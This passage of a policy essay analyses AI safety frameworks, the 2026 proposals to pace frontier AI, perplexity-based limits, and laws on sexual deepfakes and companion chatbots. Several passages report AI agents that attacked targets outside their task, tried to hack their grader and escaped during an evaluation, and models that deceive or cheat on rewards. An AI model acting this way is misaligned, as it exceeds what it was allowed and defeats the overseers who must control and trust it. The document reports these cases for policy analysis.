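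New York's RAISE Act requires much the same as SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Outside experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers for dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. This requirement is closer to the British standard of 2023, but companies still choose the tiers.

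Deliberate advocacy explains how frameworks got into law better than the garbage can model does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center on AI governance, describes the frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic writes that it hoped from the beginning that policies like its own would inform legislation. It wrote this after the laws existed, so hindsight may have simplified its account, but other companies did copy the policy within months, and lawmakers followed. Company power probably helped too, since legislators adopted a measure that large developers already had and let them keep control of its most important part.

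### Learning thresholds by using them

Defenders of the frameworks argue that nobody could have set good levels in 2023, when the leading models did little more than chat. In their view, a company has to choose a rough level, test models against it, and then correct it. British officials expected this process from the start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends agreeing on safeguards now, "learning from experience" and strengthening the rules as models improve.

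OpenAI has begun to apply this to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, proposes that developers document their safety evidence before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The goal is a safety case, a structured argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change with practice.

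Anthropic's record partly supports the defense. Its danger level for new biological weapons now specifies the team, the missing expert and the scale of harm, and its danger level for AI research has become more exact with each revision. The company also publishes a log of its changes and has admitted breaking its own rules, mostly in small ways. In 2024, for instance, it finished one set of evaluations three days late.

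Anthropic responded to that breach by doubling the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible. But the narrower security standard and the missing promise to pause also weakened its commitments. Over three years, the company has described several dangers more exactly while promising less about what it will do when they arise.

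Experience could justify both changes by showing that a promise was unworkable or a definition was vague. But a company protecting its revenue would make the same revisions and give the same reasons. It would be easier to tell learning from self-interest if an outside reviewer had to examine any weaker commitment before it took effect. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but the company can change the policy itself with only its board's approval, after consulting a trust it set up to oversee its mission. California requires companies to publish a justification, but they can do so up to 30 days after the change.

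## The 2026 proposals to limit how fast AI advances

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that if one careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace. A limit on every frontier developer would avoid that problem. Between July and December 2026, AI company employees, executives and legislators proposed several such limits. Supporters call the idea "pacing" and distinguish it from a pause because development would continue at a slower rate.

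### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying it expected that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would have to slow it down (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI did not specify how fast would be too fast.

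Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build the next generation. Amodei believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

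The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

On November 30 Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their release or further training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two principles concern speed, with a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement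 and some control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the first of those limits, Amodei suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Others had already proposed such waits. On November 11, annawang (2026) suggested in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the wait start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, and noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had discussed nine months. Because these figures range from 10 days to nine months, it seems unlikely that anyone knows how long the necessary testing takes.

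Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The effect is small because a company can continue its research during the wait with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but this explanation does not.

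Also on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

### Bills in Congress and California

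By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

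The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with pace, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is too late if Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is right.

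Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which gives supporters of regulation an opportunity they have lacked. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

California may move sooner. On December 8, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its terms. From April 1, 2027, the largest developers could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to frontier AI research. For a set period after last changing a model, they could test it and sell access to it but not use it to automate that research. The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.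 The European compute threshold is the same, but California's existing law uses 10^26.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests basing its limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued for this on November 22, eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The product of these is 0.04. Perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.04, or about 2.24, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the third token a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.4, the product rises to 0.0625 and perplexity falls to 2. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

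Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls from 0.80 to 0.69 in the example. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures to encourage shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out material from its own codebase, so the figures are comparable with one another, but progress on other kinds of text may differ.

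Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, where perplexity is about 2. A model developer would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to work out what the new capabilities are.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

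Its first drawback is that it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, solve problems and behave as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives figures for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
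| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change the perplexity figure through how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, but a limit on low perplexity would never apply to it. An auditor would notice this change but might miss a subtler one.

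Companies can also get different figures without cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. A company that divides the passage into 130 tokens would report an average loss of 0.92, while one that divides it into 170 would report 0.71 and seem much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same passage.

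The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because a model can learn to get its rewards by cheating. Discussing Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could also look for better training methods while the limit is in place. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused methods would build up and a company could then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit.

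These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a perplexity-only limit, if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan's preferred measures are overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two capture the danger more directly, but Anthropic's trouble defining a doubling of research speed suggests they will be harder to specify.

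### A measuring tool before a danger

Developers had used perplexity for years to forecast how good a model would be. OpenAI then proposed it as a safety limit without specifying what would go wrong beyond it. Pachocki writes of the expected capabilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that current tests may not cover them. This looks like an example of the garbage can model, in which a solution can exist before the problem it is meant to solve.

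The best argument for using perplexity is that nobody can list the next dangerous abilities, so nobody can write tests for all of them, and a general measure may give some warning. Pachocki also says that as models improve, they recognize tests more often, and current ways of checking their behavior become less reliable. Developers would stay below a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding or monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning.

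This gives the limit a purpose. Pachocki expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.7, but the companies would still have to agree on where to stop. They would then face the same difficulty as the European Commission with its compute threshold, because a measure of general progress can identify the most advanced models but not which of them are dangerous.

### One worry and many remedies

| Proposal | Danger | Measure | Where it applies |
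|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Development too fast to manage | Tools for slowing down | If a slowdown becomes necessary |
| Amodei's November plan | Recursive self-improvement, loss of control, biological and cyber misuse | Testing, embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days | For the wait, models with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| OpenAI's limits | Unknown abilities, weaker monitoring | Agreed limits with safeguards before each step | A level still to be agreed |
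| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous frontier models | Evaluations, power to block | Models the government finds dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Dangerous frontier models | Approval before release | Advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, including their unintended actions | Evaluators, liability, limits on growth in capabilities | For growth, limits the government may set |
| SB 27 | Loss of human control as AI automates research | Cap on research computing, a wait | $1 billion in yearly research spending and a model above 10^25 operations |

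The companies agree more about the problem than about the solution. In its endorsement of the letter, OpenAI expresses concern that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee, as do Amodei in both essays and Kaplan in his reply. Misuse is more prominent in the proposals for testing. Concentration of power gets much less attention, except as a danger from authoritarian states.

However, their shared worry is the speed of AI development rather than a particular harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that "no one knows" what pacing means, and that the underlying concern is AI developing faster than people can deal with it. Someone who opposes most safety rules could therefore support pacing to give companies time to fix their software before attackers get better models, or to avoid a government crackdown. In the garbage can model, a solution that appeals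 to people with such different problems has a good chance of adoption.

Amodei's botnet scenario describes a harm more exactly than anything else in these proposals, including the damage and how a swarm of agents would cause it. But the wait of 60 to 90 days doesn't define a level of danger, and someone would still have to decide which models count as "significantly greater" and must wait.

### The incidents of 2026

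Supporters of pacing can answer that the danger came first, and the dates in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) largely support them. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, a week before the employees' letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped.

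Amodei's reasons for having opposed a slowdown earlier are better evidence than the dates. The idea of a pause had circulated since an open letter in 2023. Amodei argues that nobody could have used the extra time well then, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, and researchers can study why. Amodei changed his mind in response to evidence, as the learning explanation would predict.

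The Hugging Face incident can't have started the campaign, because Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had also complained that politics was far too slow for AI. The incident probably helped an existing idea spread.

The escape of OpenAI's agents also supports some of the measures better than others. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that the test environment was insecure. A wait before using a new model for research would still allow evaluations, and the agents escaped during one. The case for the wait rests instead on AI's growing part in AI research, and the evidence for that is faster progress.

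Many of the detailed mechanisms came from deliberate advocacy. The AI Futures Project had already discussed delaying the use of new models for research, and Lifland and colleagues say they advised the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 27, on the bill. They hope the bill will lead to a longer slowdown. Leicht urges others to prepare workable mechanisms now, arguing that frightened politicians will otherwise shut down one or two laboratories. This is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before the policy window opens.

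### The charge of regulatory capture

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In regulatory capture, companies get rules that serve them instead of the public. A leading company could benefit from a rule that kept its rivals from catching up, or from requirements that only rich companies could afford.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to the September plan. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, not that governments should leave AI companies alone.

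The best reply to Sacks is in the plan's terms. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one weak national rule and immunity for obeying it. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs.

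These terms make capture less likely but don't rule it out, since Congress could drop them and keep the parts that suit large companies. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that many people outside Anthropic were unenthusiastic about the plan and that some thought it too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

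Anthropic's response to SB 27 will be a better test of the charge than the essays are, because the bill's cap would take computing power away from the research the leading companies rely on to stay ahead. Sacks's explanation will look weak if Anthropic supports a strict cap, and much stronger if the company praises pacing in general but lobbies to raise the cap or shorten the wait.

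## Laws that followed a known harm: sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots

The proposals to slow AI mostly concern dangers that their supporters expect, but two American laws of 2025 responded to harms that had already happened to particular people, so they should be hard to explain with the garbage can model. The federal Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes). California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can play the part of a friend or romantic partner, and followed the deaths of young users.

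### The Take It Down Act

Journalists reported on AI-generated sexual fakes of actresses in December 2017, and by 2023 the tools were simple enough for schoolchildren to use. In October of that year, a student in Aledo, Texas, made fake nude pictures of several classmates and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, later spoke publicly about it, and her family asked Senator Ted Cruz for help. Cruz said the pictures had stayed up for almost nine months before he got the company to remove them.

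Cruz unveiled the bill on June 18, 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It did not become law before that Congress ended, and he reintroduced it on January 16, 2025 (Legisletter's *S. 146* gives the dates). The Senate passed it unanimously four weeks later, the House passed it on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The problem came before this bill, but more than seven years passed between the first reports and the law, so a known harm was not enough to make Congress act. Kingdon's policy window explains the timing better. By 2025, young victims were willing to speak, the bill was finished, and the First Lady, Melania Trump, was championing it.

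The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone recognizable by a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature. If the person is an adult, the publisher must intend or cause psychological, financial or reputational harm. A fake counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 19, 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

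This law has all three parts of a defined problem, and its threshold for required action is a single image. Congress did not have to agree on how likely the harm was or how much of it to accept.

The Take It Down Act's precise definition leaves out some similar harms. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, warns in *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act* that protection is uncertain for people whose faces are not visible. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn describe on the technology site Techdirt how, around the beginning of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok made pictures of people, including children, in bikinis at strangers' request. Many of those pictures probably fall outside the Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts.

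### Prosecutions and warning letters

In April 2026 James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had used more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). In September a court sentenced him to 15 years, 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down' Act Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. The Act allows at most three years for each offense, so most of the sentence probably rests on the other charges. Prosecutors can evidently use the Act, but Strahler would likely have gone to prison without it.

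The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. In May 2026 the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. It also warned 12 sites that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. It warned them only for not giving victims a way to request removal, because the Act does not forbid the tools themselves. A site could apparently resolve the warning by adding a request form and continue selling its tool. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) for victims whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours.

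While Congress was debating the bill, digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised the main objection to the removal duty, that platforms will take down lawful material. A platform that thinks a request has a one in ten chance of being valid faces an expected penalty of as much as $5,300 if it leaves the image up. Removing the image usually risks nothing, since the Act protects good-faith removal even if the image turns out to be lawful. Unlike the criminal offense, the removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal.

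Supporters can reply that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that a platform breaks the law only if it fails to "reasonably comply". They can add that a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, while a victim can't recall one that has spread. That is a good reason to prefer a fast procedure, but it is weaker because the Act doesn't require platforms to restore lawful images. The Act also doesn't require them to publish how many requests they receive or how many prove unfounded, so it may be hard to find out whether they more often remove lawful images or leave up unlawful ones.

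### SB 243 and the deaths of young users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In December a lawsuit in Texas alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager with autism to harm himself.

State Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). In *Companion chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, 2025), the bill's author begins the case for it with the Florida death, and the committee adds other deaths, including that of a Belgian man in 2023.

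The bill was already more than two months old when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT, though people often connect the law with his death. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that his death, and news of Meta documents about "romantic" chats with children, brought the bill more attention. In September, the Assembly passed it 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

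*Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) bars an operator from letting a chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service.

| | Take It Down Act | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Publication of an intimate image, real or fake, without consent | Content about suicide or self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a chatbot for a person |
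| Victim | An identifiable individual | A user, with extra protection for known minors |
| Duty | Do not publish; platforms must remove within 48 hours | Keep a suicide protocol, disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind minors every three hours to take a break |
| Penalty | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

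SB 243 also sets a clear threshold for action, since a single expression of suicidal thoughts requires a referral. However, the link between AI and the harm is harder to prove than under the Take It Down Act. Publishing a fake nude is itself the injury, whereas a suicide has many causes, and a court would have to decide how much a missing safeguard contributed. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that a person can sue only over a concrete injury, so a missed disclosure that hurt nobody would not be enough.

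### Old measures for new harms

Even these laws contain measures designed for other problems. The Take It Down Act's full title mentions deepfakes, but its first new offense concerns real intimate photographs. In November 2017, just before the first reports of deepfakes, Senator Amy Klobuchar, the Act's leading Democratic supporter, backed a bill to make publishing such photographs a federal crime. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, and its removal procedure resembles the one Congress created for copyright in 1998. It shares its name with *Take It Down*, a voluntary service from the child protection center NCMEC that helps people remove sexual images taken before they were 18.

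Deepfakes thus gave supporters of an older proposal another chance, as we would expect if the advocacy were deliberate. But the supporters hardly had to change the problem to fit the proposal. A convincing fake can humiliate someone much as a real photograph can, so it made sense to apply the same remedy to both.

One of SB 243's main duties, disclosing that a chatbot is not a person, matches the harm less closely. A 2018 California law already required some bots to identify themselves so that they would not mislead buyers and voters. SB 243 extended disclosure to companion chatbots, but the boy in Florida reportedly knew that his chatbot was not a person. A reminder might still interrupt a long conversation or help a more confused user. As a response to his death, though, the disclosure duty is the clearest garbage can feature in either law, because it applies an existing remedy for deception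 to a problem of emotional dependence.

Meanwhile, legislators removed some provisions that addressed the harm more directly. The July 2025 version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged and required independent audits. It would also have required operators to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide first. Under the final law, operators must report only the number of crisis referrals and a description of their protocols. The committee had warned that the reports might violate free speech rights, and an industry coalition opposed the bill. Either could explain the change.

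A year later, California applied existing age checks to chatbots. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which requires operators to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. It relies on age checks from two earlier California laws, one about operating systems and app stores and the other about social media (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It was one of 13 child safety bills that Newsom signed that day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

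Much of Adam's Law came out of earlier efforts to regulate companion chatbots. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. Its sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. According to *Companion chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), they dropped the measure after child safety groups and others criticized both its content and the process. Legislators then used its framework for the new bill. Because the same promoters kept looking for a way to get rules adopted, deliberate advocacy explains this history better than chance timing does.

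Adam's Law replaces SB 243's protections for minors before operators have filed their first annual reports, which are due from July 2027. Legislators could not have learned from those reports whether the original rules worked, so learning by doing explains less of this change.

### Whether a referral would have helped

There is little evidence that SB 243's duties prevent suicides. OpenAI, as a defendant, has argued in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is correct, referrals alone did not save him. SB 243 also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

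Defenders can answer that a referral costs almost nothing and might help someone else. The required protocol must also address what the chatbot writes, which may matter more. According to court filings, ChatGPT discouraged Raine from turning to his parents. A rule that stopped such replies would address the alleged harm more directly than a hotline number, provided it worked in long conversations as well as in short tests.

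Adam's Law may eventually provide better evidence, because it requires independent audits and a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, but most of its duties start in July 2027. Until there are results, the two California laws remain unproven as solutions, though the problem they address is well identified.

### Dangers that have not happened yet

Lawmakers could define the problems with sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots fairly easily because they knew who the victims were, the harm had already happened, and they could name something to forbid.

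Known victims matter for enforcement as well as for publicity. Under the Take It Down Act, removal starts with a request from the person in the image, and under SB 243 an injured person can sue. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, nobody could say beforehand who the victims would be. Someone else would have to act for them before they were hurt, most likely a regulator with the power to examine models.

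Smaller versions of a harm can be on record before the full harm has ever occurred. AI agents have already attacked real organizations during the British institute's tests and OpenAI's own evaluations. Legislators could use those incidents to define one harm quite precisely, as an agent breaking into a system outside its task. This would help less with a danger that arrives without smaller incidents first.

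A past harm can also help people recognize a future one. The risk assessments in Adam's Law cover physical and financial harm to children, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, whether or not a particular chatbot has caused any of them. Legislators could look to several deaths as examples of what they were trying to prevent. Past epidemics show what harm from biological weapons could look like, but AI's potential role has to be estimated from tests and expert judgment.

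The idea of a forbidden act is the easiest part of these laws to apply to other AI risks. Governments punish drunk driving even when nobody is hurt, and the Take It Down Act punishes some threats to publish an image before anyone publishes it. SB 243 forbids running a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol, whether or not a user is in danger. A government could similarly forbid running AI agents on the open internet without monitoring, or releasing a model that gives instructions for a biological weapon. California's SB 53 names catastrophic acts of this kind but lets developers choose the tests and safeguards.

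This becomes harder when the danger is what a tool can do and the tool also has lawful uses. In 2026 Minnesota went further than the Take It Down Act and banned nudification tools themselves. Masnick condemns the tools but calls the ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional, partly because it also covers images that people consent to. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on August 1. Masnick and Gellis report that a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, so the constitutional question remained open.

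An AI model that finds software flaws presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the people who repair systems need that skill as much as attackers do. A government can ban attacks without much argument, but to ban a model it has to decide how much of the skill is too much, and it can't settle that by looking at past harm.

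## The same few companies and the changing officials

To decide how much hacking skill is too much in an AI model, a government has to know what the model can do, and the company that built it usually knows the most. Ministers and agency heads change while the same few companies keep building the models. This fits awkwardly with the garbage can model's third condition, fluid participation, which requires that the people deciding, or at least the effort they give, change from one decision to the next.

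### Who signed what

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The EU opened its Code of Practice for signature in the summer of 2025. The American testing center reached testing agreements with two developers in 2024 and three more in 2026.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | US testing agreement |
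|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | — |
| xAI | — | Yes | Safety chapter only | 2026 |
| Mistral AI | — | Yes | Yes | — |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft took part every time. The seventh company at the White House was Inflection AI, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Its former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, now runs Microsoft's AI division, so one of the original participants is still present, but at a different company.

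Britain's institute has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only with the companies' consent.

The same companies appear repeatedly in the table because governments invited those that train the most capable models. This doesn't show that the companies got what they wanted. A government can also examine a company's models without the company taking part. DeepSeek signed none of the three sets of promises, but the American center was still able to test its models because anyone can download them.

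Meta fits the garbage can model better than the others. It signed in 2023 and 2024, then refused to sign the EU Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In the model, participation is fluid even when the same participant only changes how much effort it gives.

### Who held office

The government posts changed hands much more often.

| Post | First holder in this period | Later holders include |
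|---|---|---|
| British prime minister | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham |
| British technology secretary | Michelle Donelan | Peter Kyle, Liz Kendall |
| US president | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| US commerce secretary | Gina Raimondo | Howard Lutnick |
| Head of the US testing center | Elizabeth Kelly | Collin Burns, Chris Fall, Arvind Raman (acting) |
| EU commissioner responsible for AI | Thierry Breton | Henna Virkkunen |

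Over the same years, Dario Amodei has led Anthropic continuously, and Sam Altman has led OpenAI except for five days in November 2023 after its board removed him. Governments have somewhat more continuity than this contrast suggests. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it published the Code, and many civil servants stay in their jobs when a minister leaves.

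Some officials moved to the companies. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, and later that year Sunak became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, under rules that barred him from lobbying the British government for them. Burns briefly moved from a company to government. None of these moves proves that anyone made an improper decision while in office. But a government that learns by doing needs people or records to preserve what it has learned, and when experienced officials leave for a developer, the developer benefits from their experience.

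### What the simulation does with fixed participants

Cohen, March and Olsen also simulated organizations whose participants can't move around. In the 1972 program's specialized decision structure, each of the ten participants may work on only one choice, and each choice has only one participant. Cohen and colleagues found that when problems in such an organization have open access, meaning they can go to any choice, it makes nearly every decision put before it and "solves virtually no problems".

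Suppose the load is moderate, so that each problem needs 2.2 units of energy, and every participant has the same amount of energy. The one participant at each choice can then supply 0.33 units a period. In the first period, two problems attach to the first choice. They need 4.4 units and receive 0.33, which leaves a gap of 4.07. When the second choice opens, the gap there would be only 1.1 + 2.2 = 3.3 for each problem, so both move. The two problems that appear in the second period also attach to the new choice. No problems remain at the first choice, so its participant makes it by flight.

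This happens again whenever a choice opens. By the end of the tenth period, the organization has made nine choices by flight, and all 20 problems are at the tenth choice. Together they need 44 units, which the single participant there would take more than 130 periods to supply, but only ten periods remain in the run. The other nine participants have nothing left to do, but they aren't allowed to help.

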